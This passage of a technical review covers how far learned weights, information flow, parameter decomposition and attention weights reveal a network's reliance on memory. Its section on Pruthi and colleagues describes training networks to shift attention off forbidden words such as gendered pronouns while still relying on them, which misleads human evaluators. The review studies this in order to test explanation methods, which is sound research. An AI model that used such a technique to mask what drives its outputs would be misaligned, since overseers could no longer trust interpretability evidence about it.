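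One reason for the mismatch is that the network's activity covered little of the space its weights could act on, with fewer than ten directions accounting for over 95% of its variation. Another reason is that training changed the overall structure of $W_h$ only slightly, so much of it still reflected its random initial values.

These networks also have a route for memory that no learned weight measures. Their update rule, with the noise left out, amounts to:

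$$h_{t+1} = 0.9\,h_t + 0.1\,\big(W_h \tanh(h_t) + W_x x_t\big)$$

Each unit keeps 90% of its activity from one step to the next, regardless of $W_h$. A network with $W_h$ set to zero would therefore still have a short memory, but every score of memory reliance based on $W_h$ would be zero.

### When memory and input agree

Rescaled networks behave alike on every input, while redundancy creates pairs of networks that behave alike only on the data. In the earlier example, the memory $h$ holds an exact copy of the current input $x$, so $y = x$ and $y = (x + h)/2$ give the same output. So does $y = 100h - 99x$, whose large weights nearly cancel.

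These solutions are equally accurate on such data, so the one that training reaches depends partly on the random starting weights. In a linear network that learns by reducing its squared error, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the error times the signal that the weight multiplies. The two signals are equal, so the two weights always change by the same amount and the difference between them stays fixed. If the input's weight starts at 0.3 and the memory's at −0.1, training takes them to 0.7 and 0.3. A different starting difference would give a different split. Engineers often add a penalty on large weights, which pulls the two towards an even split, but this is an effect of the penalty and isn't evidence about the task.

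In practice, the memory $h$ is rarely a perfect copy of the input $x$. If they typically differ by 0.01, the outputs of $y = x$ and $y = (x+h)/2$ differ by 0.005, which is easily lost in noise. The outputs of $y = x$ and $y = 100h - 99x$ differ by 1, so training would soon rule out the second. When $h$ and $x$ are nearly redundant, training can therefore still arrive at different moderate solutions, but not at extreme ones.

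Brett Wujek, another SAS employee who answered rboire, suggested training a decision tree to imitate the network's outputs and reading the inputs' importance from the tree. That avoids the rescaling problem, because the tree never uses the network's weights. It doesn't help with redundancy, because the two networks produce identical training data for the tree, so the tree would have to give the same answer for both.

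The learned weights do better than the tree here. If an experimenter transplants a memory of 1 into a run where the current input is 0, the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.5, as expected from their weights. In a linear network, the weights therefore show what would happen if memory and input disagreed, but not how much each contributes while they agree. Attention weights can be ambiguous for a similar reason, because moving attention between two tokens with the same value vector doesn't change the output.

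### Formal definitions of information flow

If the size of a connection is a poor guide, one alternative is to measure the information that passes along it. This is usually done with mutual information, $I(M; E)$, the amount by which knowing a signal $E$ reduces uncertainty about a message $M$. Rescaling the signal does not change $I(M; E)$, because a signal multiplied by 100 is just as informative.

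Mutual information can still fail to detect a memory that the network relies on. Let $M$ be a random bit that arrived in the past and $Z$ another random bit. The memory stores 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match, and $Z$ then arrives as the current input. The memory is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever $M$ was, so it has no mutual information with $M$. The current input has none either, but the two together determine $M$ exactly.

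Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, therefore define flow using combinations of signals. A connection $E$ carries information about $M$ if there is some set $S$ of other connections at the same moment for which

$$I(M; E \mid S) > 0$$

$E$ must give an observer who already knows $S$ more information about $M$. In the example, an observer who knows $Z$ can work out $M$ from the memory, so the memory carries one bit of information about $M$. Under this definition, whenever the output depends on the message, an unbroken path of connections carries information about the message from the input to the output.

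Under this definition, the current input $Z$ also counts as carrying information about the past, even though it is a fresh random bit, because an observer who already knows the memory can work out $M$ from $Z$. The definition identifies every signal that helps convey the message, but it can't be used to tell which one is the source.

Measured information flow also doesn't show how strongly a signal affects the output. Without noise, two connections leaving the same unit with weights of 0.001 and 10 carry the same information, though the weaker one may have almost no effect on the output. A connection can also carry information to a unit whose output the rest of the network doesn't use. An experimenter has to compare measured flow with the results of interventions to learn whether it indicates influence.

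In *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) studied networks whose predictions were biased with respect to a protected attribute, such as a person's sex. They measured how much information about the attribute each connection carried, then removed connections and recorded the change in bias. Removing connections with larger flows reduced the bias more. Measured flow can therefore suggest where to intervene, even though its definition doesn't guarantee this. But measuring flow requires observing the network's activity on data, so the result doesn't support scores computed from learned weights alone.

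### The same problem in neuroscience

Unlike researchers studying artificial networks, neuroscientists usually cannot measure the connections in a brain area. They can record its activity, and they want to know which activity the area generates itself and which comes from elsewhere. Suppose the activity follows $h_{t+1} = A h_t + u_t$, where $A$ describes the recurrent connections and $u_t$ is the outside input. The average activity over many repetitions can't separate the two, because for any choice of $A$, some sequence of inputs reproduces that average exactly.

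Galgali, Sahani and Mante (2023), in *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation*, use the differences between repetitions instead. If the input is the same on every repetition apart from brief noise, subtracting the average activity removes it. The remainder $r_t$ then follows

$$r_{t+1} = A r_t + \text{noise}$$

so the way a chance deviation grows or fades reveals the recurrent part. In the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, they found recurrent activity in which such deviations died away. Their analysis suggested that the strong rotating patterns seen during eye movements came from inputs from other areas. The method depends on its assumption about the input, because an outside signal that varied slowly between repetitions would look like recurrence.

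Inferring connections from activity is harder still. Das and Fiete (2020) found in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* that even sophisticated methods tend to report connections between neurons that are highly correlated but not connected. These errors persist even with unlimited data from every neuron, because the model used for the inference never matches the real circuit exactly. Researchers who study artificial networks avoid these errors because they can read every connection directly, but they still can't tell from the connections alone which ones matter for the activity that occurs.

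### Splitting learned weights into working parts

Some researchers accept that individual weights are hard to interpret and look for units that are easier to interpret. Parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, splits a network's learned weights into a sum of simpler components, aiming for only a few to be needed for any one input. Bushnaq and colleagues published a version that needs less computation later that year, but both papers dealt mainly with toy models.

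The two-unit example shows why this might help. Its first-layer weights split into two components, one that reads only the memory and one that reads only the current input:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Removing the memory component distinguishes the linear network from the ReLU network, even though their weights are identical. In the linear network, the memory cancels out, so removing it does not change the output. The memory acts as a gate in the ReLU network, so removing it changes the output for some inputs.

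Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter version to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. A second network learns to predict which components each token needs. Training then removes the components predicted to be unnecessary, fully or in part, in many combinations, including ones chosen to do as much damage as possible. This guards against cases where two components cancel each other out, so that removing both is harmless but removing either alone is not.

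The procedure found about 10,000 active components, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each token. Bushnaq and colleagues calculated from the components how strongly each query component in the second layer would interact with each key component at different distances in the text. One pair stood out for favouring the most recent tokens, and did so in several attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer). When they removed query components one at a time, only removing that pair's query component greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

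This is about the best case for reading memory use from learned weights, and it still relied on data in three ways. The method used a large body of text to find the components. The interaction score needed the typical sign of each component's activity, which comes from running the model. The score also describes what a pair would do if both components were active, so data was needed to show how often these two are active, which was on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. For a pair that is rarely active, a high score would be weak evidence of what the model does on ordinary text.

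The decomposition is also only approximate. With only the necessary components, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. Given enough steps, an automated search could still find combinations of supposedly unnecessary components that drastically changed the model's output. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 with a 20-step search and 25 with a 160-step search. Bushnaq and colleagues would like the decomposition to be much more resistant to such searches, though they don't think complete resistance is necessary or even desirable.

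Larger models are a harder test. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that a matrix can be split in many ways and that the weights alone do not identify the parts a model uses. Their method ties each component to a pattern in the model's activity. They compared it with that of Bushnaq and colleagues on one matrix from each of three models. A language model saw four examples on which a component was active and one on which a different component was active, and had to pick the odd one out:

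| Model | Cao and colleagues' method | Bushnaq and colleagues' method | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% | 20% |

Cao and colleagues were testing their own method, and they used only one matrix per model. But they also removed components from the weights and measured whether the effects stayed on the intended patterns. On Qwen-3-8B, their components did 6.7 times as well as randomly chosen ones, while the older method's components did 0.9 times as well as random ones. Using activity to choose the components seems to be a real advantage at this size, which fits the argument that the weights alone don't determine which components to choose.

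Fully decomposing a large model also takes vast computing power, according to Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. Their method looks only for the components that process chosen inputs and leaves everything else in one large component. They used it to extract the parts of a four-layer model that handle CSS, the language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the computation of the published decomposition. In a 12-layer model, they removed and rewired memorised sequences with negligible effects on other text. A researcher who wants to know how a model recalls one kind of information may therefore not need to decompose the whole model.

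### Training networks with few connections

Another approach is to train models so that their weights are readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which most learned weights were exactly zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. They then removed the parts of the model that a particular task did not need.

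One task was to close quoted text in computer code with the right mark, single or double. Only an earlier token shows which mark is right. In the circuit for this task, one unit detected quotation marks and another distinguished single from double. An attention head used the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the quoted text. Here the connections do show how a piece of memory reaches the output.

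Making the weights sparser made the models less capable, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. A sparse model may also solve a task differently from an ordinary one, so its circuit is weak evidence about how other models use their memory.

Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire thinks ordinary networks need less untangling than most researchers assume. In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the units in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that labeling units by their jobs can guarantee a complete picture, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Even a correct label describes when a unit is active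 without showing whether the memory or the current input activated it.

### How far a complete account has got

The largest efforts to explain whole networks now have more modest goals. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. A complete account has proven difficult, and the team now prioritizes work that should help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

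These decisions only partly reflect a judgement of the method, since Lindsey also cites a growing need to investigate misbehaviour in current models and to monitor reasoning that they do not write down. Even so, the decisions make it unwise to wait for a full explanation of a network's weights before asking what it does with its memory. That question is much narrower. Bushnaq and colleagues found the component for recent tokens even though most of the model's other computations remained unexplained.

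## Experiments that test attention weights as explanations

Attention weights describe a particular run of the network, so they look like better evidence of memory use than learned weights do. Researchers often interpret a map of attention weights as showing what the network is remembering.

Bramlage and Cortese (2020), in *Attention or memory?*, studied the attention weights of an agent in a simulated T-maze, adapted from experiments on rodents. The agent sees only the five-by-five patch of cells around itself. To earn rewards, it has to walk a figure of eight past two reward sites, at the top left and top right. It has no recurrent state and instead applies attention to its last 32 observations, enough for three or four trips along the maze. All four attention heads gave high weights to the moment when the latest reward first came into view, and two also gave high weights to moments in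 the central corridor. Bramlage and Cortese describe this as a working memory.

The map shows which stored observations the agent weighted most heavily, but not whether its choice of turn depended on them. In runs where the agent took so long that the reward sighting dropped out of the 32-step window, it turned left or right at random. This is better evidence because it is nearly an ablation of that one memory, and it supports Bramlage and Cortese's reading.

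Another of their checks is harder to interpret. They replaced every observation that didn't show a reward with a random one that also showed none. The trained agent could no longer solve the maze, even though the observation that all its heads highlighted was intact. Bramlage and Cortese infer that it also needed a more general memory of where it had been. But they appear to have replaced the current view as well as the past ones, so the agent may have failed because it couldn't see where it was. Randomising only the past observations would have separated these explanations.

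### Comparing attention with gradients and leave-one-out

The main dispute over attention weights began in 2019 with experiments on text classifiers. Jain and Wallace trained networks to classify film reviews by sentiment, sort news articles, recognise diabetes from hospital discharge notes and answer questions about short passages, among other tasks. In most of these networks, one LSTM processes the text forwards and another processes it backwards. A single attention layer then takes a weighted sum of their states.

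For each text, they ranked the words by attention weight and compared this ranking with the rankings from gradient importance and leave-one-out. Their measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on about 70% of pairs. Jain and Wallace also tested a simpler network without recurrence, in which the vector at each position depends only on the word there. Where the table gives a range, it covers the two classes in the task:

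| Task | Recurrent network, gradients | Recurrent network, leave-one-out | Network without recurrence, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

Jain and Wallace suggest that attention agrees poorly with the other measures in recurrent networks because the state at each word already contains information from other words. If "not" alters the state at the next word, "good", then attention to the position of "good" may be drawing on the memory of "not". An attention weight on the latest word can therefore reflect the use of memory.

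Jain and Wallace acknowledge that long texts lower τ because they contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is mostly noise. The same noise should also lower τ between gradients and leave-one-out, but that τ was on average more than 0.2 higher than τ between attention and leave-one-out.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights directly while leaving the recurrent states alone. For one negative film review, the network gave most of its attention to the word "waste". Shuffling the attention weights among the words typically moved the prediction by only 0.006. They also searched for attention weights that were as different as possible from the originals but kept the prediction within 0.01. In this review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" and still get the same prediction. For many texts, the difference between the original weights and those they found was close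 to 0.69, on a scale from 0 for identical sets of weights to 0.69 for sets with no overlap.

Such alternatives are easy to find because many sets of attention weights give the same total. If the classifier produces a single score, that score depends on

$$\sum_t \alpha_t s_t$$

where $s_t$ is the score that the final layer would give to the state at position $t$ alone. Suppose three states score −4, −4 and 1. Attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a total of −3.5, and so do attention weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The film reviews average 179 words, so the search can adjust 179 attention weights while only having to keep their sum at 1 and the total score roughly the same.

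The first two states in this example are interchangeable, so this is another case of redundancy. The original attention weights still correctly describe what the network combined, but they are a poor guide to which states are necessary for the output. The results for diabetes fit this account. When the network predicted that a patient had the disease, shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few words in the notes are almost enough to make the diagnosis and no other words can replace them.

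### Removing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set an easier standard by asking only whether attention weights identify which of the vectors entering the attention layer matter, regardless of what earlier layers had done to those vectors. Their networks sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings. To remove a vector, they set its attention weight to zero, scaled up the other weights to sum to 1 again, and reran the final layer.

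Removing the item with the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, but in the vast majority of cases the network's decision stayed the same. Redundancy again explains some of this, since a question about sport may contain several sentences that are each enough to identify its topic.

To deal with that, Serrano and Smith removed items one after another until the decision changed. A good ranking of the items should require few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In every network whose encoder mixed neighbouring words or sentences, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In 10 of these 16 networks, it needed fewer removals on more than half of the test texts.

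The comparison somewhat favours gradients, because the gradient Serrano and Smith use has a sign and so ranks the items that support the decision first. Attention weights don't distinguish support from opposition, so removing items in order of attention may start with some that oppose the decision, which delays the change in the decision. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that a high attention weight might be appropriate for an item that pushes towards another answer.

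Their comparison of encoders is less open to this objection. With recurrent encoders, they often had to remove a large share of the items before the decision changed. They had to remove fewer when each vector drew only on its close neighbours, and far fewer when each vector represented a single word. In the last case, attention weights did about as well as gradients or better. The recurrent networks had evidently spread the useful information over many positions, which makes it hard to trace an attention weight to one moment in the past.

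### The objection that attention was detached from the model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but reject the argument from alternative attention weights. A trained network computes its attention weights using parameters it learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace instead chose new attention weights separately for each text, and a single network may not be able to produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention provides an explanation, though not necessarily the only one. They propose four tests and run them on some of Jain and Wallace's tasks.

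In their first test, Wiegreffe and Pinter replace the learned attention with uniform attention, which weights every position equally, and retrain the network. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when the network finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms. On the diabetes task, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. On the two news tasks it hardly changed (0.964 to 0.960 and 0.942 to 0.934), so they dropped those tasks. If a network does just as well with uniform attention, we should expect shuffling its attention weights to have little effect.

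In the second test, they trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention weights vary from that alone. On short film reviews, the weights were similar across the eight networks. On notes from patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much that the alternatives Jain and Wallace found look less remarkable.

The third test checks whether the attention weights are useful to another network. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that processes each word separately, and made it combine the words using attention weights from elsewhere. The table gives its F1 scores:

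| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's attention weights worked better than those the simple network learned for itself, so they are clearly not arbitrary. However, this is evidence about the task more than about the LSTM. The highlighted words are informative, but the LSTM could still have relied on other words or on information its recurrent states had carried from elsewhere. Tests of Garson's score and the signed score had the same weakness when they used simulated data to decide which variables were important.

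The fourth test meets the objection about detached attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to give the same predictions as the first while making its attention weights as different as possible. They minimised

$$\text{difference in predictions} - \lambda \times \text{difference in attention}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on changing the attention. Such networks do exist. On long film reviews, the second network reached a difference in attention of 0.615 out of a possible 0.69, with an F1 of 0.905 against 0.902 for the original. On the diabetes task, it could reach 0.409 at no cost, but at 0.646 its F1 fell to 0.690. Attention is therefore easy to change in some tasks and costly to change in others, and Jain and Wallace's search for each text had exaggerated how easy it is. Wiegreffe and Pinter nevertheless conclude that researchers should hesitate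 before treating attention weights as the one faithful account of how a network links its inputs to its outputs.

### Training a network to display misleading attention

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, took this further by choosing which words the attention should avoid. They added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

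$$-\lambda \log(1 - a)$$

Here $a$ is the total attention on a list of forbidden words. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 0.69 when these words get half the attention and 4.6 when they get 99% of it.

In one task, a network had to identify the gender of a short biography's subject, and the correct label depended only on the pronouns. An LSTM network got every case right and gave the pronouns 96.8% of its attention. A network trained without the pronouns was right only 63.3% of the time. When training penalized attention to the pronouns, that attention fell to nearly zero but accuracy stayed at 100%, so the network must still have been using them.

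Pruthi and colleagues also trained networks to tell physicians from surgeons, using data in which gender was a strong clue. They showed three graduate students the predictions with the most attended words highlighted. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and none with manipulated attention. The network with manipulated attention was about as accurate and still used gender. The students rated the trustworthiness of its highlights at 2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones.

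The LSTM network avoided the penalty by using its memory to carry information from the pronouns to neighbouring positions before the attention layer acted. When Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on the pronouns to exactly zero in the trained network, it still got over 99% of cases right. A network without recurrence couldn't move the information this way, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had instead made the vectors for the pronouns much longer, so that a tiny attention weight still passed on a lot of information. This is one reason to consider the vectors as well as the attention weights.

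The method didn't always work. When the networks had to classify film reviews with an unrelated sentence attached, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6% as its attention moved away from the review. BERT, a larger, Transformer-based network, stayed above 90%.

These results don't show that attention is misleading in networks trained in the ordinary way, because ordinary training has no penalty that pushes attention away from the words a network uses. But it also includes nothing that keeps attention on those words, and the recurrent route that Pruthi and colleagues found exists in every network that applies attention to recurrent states.

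### Does attention get the direction right?

A high attention weight can also mislead by highlighting something that counted against the answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested for this in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. They removed or masked the item that an explanation ranked highest and measured the network's confidence in its original answer. If an explanation marks an item as supporting the answer but confidence rises when the item is gone, the explanation is wrong about the direction of the item's effect.

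They applied the test to nine kinds of explanation on nine data sets. For three of these, they also tried multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, by the gradient's size alone and by its sign alone. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the direction was wrong:

| Explanation | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
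| Attention weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |

Attention weights are never negative, so they contain no information about direction, but they also often pick out the wrong item, as the third row shows. The size of the gradient contains no information about direction either, yet using it cut the errors by at least a third in every task and by three-quarters on news topics. The improvement must have come from putting a different item at the top of the ranking.

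Liu and colleagues found more errors as they added layers to a network. They acknowledge that removing an item can itself produce an unusual input, and they averaged over three ways of removing it to limit this problem. The direction of a memory's effect also matters. In the T-maze, a map with high attention on the last reward would look the same whether that memory made the agent more likely to turn left or right.

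### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the dispute is about whether an explanation has to be unique. Jain and Wallace reason that if very different attention weights would have given the same prediction, the network's actual weights can't be the reason it made that prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that whether an explanation must be unique depends on what it is for. Some researchers want only a plausible account of a decision, and several accounts can be plausible at once. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that requiring uniqueness makes sense if the aim is to establish what the network's computation depends on.

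To tell whether a network relies on its memory, we need to measure how much its output depends on that memory. If a network gives 90% of its attention to memory but would produce the same output with 10%, the 90% figure can't measure that dependence.

They also differ over what to conclude when attention and gradients disagree. Jain and Wallace say that gradients are not the ground truth, and an input with a small gradient can indeed have a large effect. But leave-one-out, which has different weaknesses, agrees with gradients more than with attention. Rankings that use gradients also did better in the removal experiments of Serrano and Smith and of Liu and colleagues. The disagreement is therefore mainly evidence against attention, at least in networks that mix information between positions before the attention layer.

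Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, think that researchers expected too much of attention weights. Most of them wanted to know which input words mattered for a prediction, and input saliency methods are designed to show that. These methods, which include gradients and leave-one-out, take into account the whole computation from input to output, while attention weights describe only one point in it. Researchers who judge attention by how well it matches gradients might as well use the gradients, which take slightly more computation to obtain but only one line of code.

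Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity, which a plain gradient measures, from saliency, which also takes the input's value into account. They admit that some saliency methods are unreliable and that scores for separate words explain a complicated network only in a narrow sense. A saliency score for an early word shows that the word mattered, but if a network has both a recurrent state and attention over the past, the score doesn't show which of them carried the information.

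They also report the criticism that the debate concentrated on tasks where attention hardly matters. Translation depends on it much more. In Pruthi and colleagues' experiments with translation from English to German, uniform attention lowered a standard quality score from 24.4 to 18.5. But training with a mild penalty cut the attention on the matching source words from 20.6% to 7.0%, and the score fell only to 23.7. A network can therefore need attention even when the attention weights don't indicate which words it is translating.

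### Tests on current language models

Most of these experiments used small classifiers with a single attention layer, so they don't show whether attention weights explain the outputs of today's language models. Those models have many layers with many heads each. The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, for example, has 28 layers of 24 heads, so it produces 672 sets of attention weights for every token, and researchers have to decide which to read or how to combine them.

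*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes a test on text-generating models, including GPT-2, OPT and two sizes of Llama 3.2. The experimenters first confirmed that their intervention had moved 16 to 24% of the attention, then checked whether the model's behaviour changed in the predicted direction. The first step matters because unchanged behaviour would prove nothing if the attention had barely moved. This design tests the effect of attention more directly than a correlation with gradients does.

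*ICE* (2026) compares explanations across seven language models, from GPT-2 to recent versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek. It scores each explanation by a win rate. A rate of about 50% is no better than chance, and anything above 60% counts as faithful. The results for attention depend heavily on the combination of model and task. With Llama 3.1, attention scored 85.2% on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but 47.5% on sorting news by topic. With GPT-2, it scored higher on news (70.8%) than on the sentence task (64.0%). On long film reviews, attention scored 71.3% with Llama 3.2 and 44.0% with GPT-2.

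Gradient-based saliency explanations also varied widely, so they need checking too. *ICE* also found no correlation between an explanation's faithfulness and its agreement with human judgement in the three models where it compared them. In Pruthi and colleagues' study, the students found misleading highlights almost as convincing as ordinary ones. A sensible-looking attention map is therefore not evidence of faithfulness, and a result from one model and task doesn't establish the same result for another.

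### When memory directs attention to the current input

Attention maps can also leave out the influence of memory. Danesh and colleagues point out that some agents compute their attention weights from both the observation and the memory, while the resulting explanation includes only the parts of the observation that received attention. The memory may have determined which parts those were.

Adding up attention shares can miss the influence of memory. Suppose the current screen contains two objects with keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values 1 and −1, and the query comes from the recurrent state. If the memory produces the query (3, 0), the scores are 3 and 0, the attention weights are about 0.95 and 0.05, and the output is about 0.9. If it produces (0, 3), the attention weights swap and the output is about −0.9. Changing the memory reverses the output, but the attention shares put memory's contribution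 at zero because all the attention is on the current input in both cases.

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built an agent of this kind to play Atari video games. An LSTM produces the queries from its state at the previous step, before it receives anything from the current frame, and the queries select parts of the screen. To test whether these queries help, they also trained a version with fixed queries and a version without queries. On seven games, the original agent's median score was 541.1% of the human level, while the other two reached 274.7% and 274.5%. These two versions did worse than the original on six of the games and better on Seaquest, where enemies appear in a regular pattern.

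Letting memory direct attention clearly helped in most of these games. The other two agents still had an LSTM, so the comparison separates the effect of memory on attention from memory's other uses. But those agents were trained separately, and their scores don't show how strongly the original agent's memory affected any particular decision.

Mott and colleagues tested how the screen influences the trained agent by inserting an extra fish into the image in Seaquest, at a time and place where none had appeared in training. The agent turned its attention to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The fish was only a picture, so the shot couldn't destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again. This shows that the agent responds to new objects and doesn't merely replay a memorised sequence. The matching test for memory would be to transplant a different state into the LSTM.

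Blanking the screen is another way to separate the two influences. Morgan, Albanna and Herman (2025), in *A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention*, trained a network on a task that neuroscientists use with monkeys. A cue appears in one of two places, the screen goes black for a step, and then four striped patches appear. In half the trials, one patch later rotates slightly, and the network has to report it. The cue indicates how likely the change is to occur in the same place. When the cue was fully reliable, the network detected about 50% of 10-degree rotations in the cued place and about 15% of those elsewhere.

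During the black screen, the attention stayed on the cued place. The attention map is good evidence of memory here, because the image was the same wherever the cue had been, so only the memory could have kept the attention there. The attention became almost even when the patches appeared, then returned to the cued place just before a change could occur.

Morgan and colleagues also forced the attention onto one place. Doing this at the moment of the change clearly altered how often and how fast the network reported a rotation. Increasing the attention to the cue while it was on the screen had almost no effect. They compare this with experiments on monkeys, in which stimulating a brain area involved in attention also had an effect only at the time of the change. But nearly all the network's attention was already on the cue, so it could barely be increased. Reducing the attention to the cue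 would have been a better test of whether the network needed that attention to form the memory.

Even at the moment of the change, the result doesn't separate the influence of memory from that of current input, because each attention weight in this network applies to a vector that combines the current image of a place with the memory of it. Forcing attention onto a place therefore increases the influence of both.

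## Combining attention weights with the vectors they multiply

How much a stored vector affects the output depends on its contents as well as its attention weight. With the same weight, a vector can add a lot to the output, add almost nothing, or cancel part of what other vectors add. Several scores try to account for this by combining each attention weight with the vector it multiplies.

An attention head mixes value vectors $v_t$ using attention weights $\alpha_t$, and the model then multiplies the result by a learned output matrix $W_O$. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so the output is

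$$o = W_O \sum_t \alpha_t v_t = \sum_t \alpha_t \tilde{v}_t, \qquad \tilde{v}_t = W_O v_t$$

Here $\tilde{v}_t$ is the projected value vector of token $t$. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so its output is a sum of the same kind, with one term for each token in each head. A token's contribution therefore depends on the size and direction of $\tilde{v}_t$ as well as on $\alpha_t$.

### Four scores for one output

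Suppose a head attends to two memory slots and the current input:

| Source | Attention weight | Projected value vector | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory slot A | 0.6 | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.3, 0) |
| Current input | 0.3 | (2, 0) | (0.6, 0) |
| Memory slot B | 0.1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.1) |

The products add up to an output of (0.3, 0.1). Memory's share of the attention weights is 70%. This would also be its share of the output if all three vectors had the same length and direction.

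Kobayashi and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the length, or norm, of its vector, which gives $\|\alpha_t \tilde{v}_t\|$. The three products have lengths of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so memory's share falls to 40%. These lengths measure each source's contribution before any cancellation. Slot A cancels half of what the current input adds, but it still counts as a 30% contribution. Garson's score similarly ignores cancellation between learned weights.

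Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, score each product by how close it is to the output:

$$c_t = \frac{\max(0,\ \|o\|_1 - \|o - \alpha_t \tilde{v}_t\|_1)}{\sum_u \max(0,\ \|o\|_1 - \|o - \alpha_u \tilde{v}_u\|_1)}$$

The symbol $\|\cdot\|_1$ means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A product scores zero if it is no closer to the output than a vector of zeros is. In the example, $\|o\|_1$ is 0.4, and the products' distances from the output are 0.7 for slot A, 0.4 for the current input and 0.3 for slot B. Only slot B, which has the smallest product, scores above zero, so memory gets 100%. The current input scores zero because it overshoots the output in the first entry, with 0.6 against 0.3.

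The signed contribution weight of Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measures how far each product reaches along the direction of the output:

$$c_t = \frac{o \cdot (\alpha_t \tilde{v}_t)}{\|o\|^2} = \alpha_t \times \frac{\|\tilde{v}_t\|}{\|o\|} \times \cos(o, \tilde{v}_t)$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For the current input, the score is (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.1 = 1.8, or 180%. Slot A scores −90% and slot B scores 10%, so memory's total score is −80%. The scores always add up to 100%.

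The −80% means that the memory products sum to a vector that points partly against the output. Memory still matters, because setting both memory products to zero would change the output from (0.3, 0.1) to (0.6, 0), which is nearly twice as long. The percentages can become very large when the products almost cancel. If slot A's vector were (−0.9, 0), the output would be (0.06, 0.1), and the percentages would be 265% for the current input and −165% for memory.

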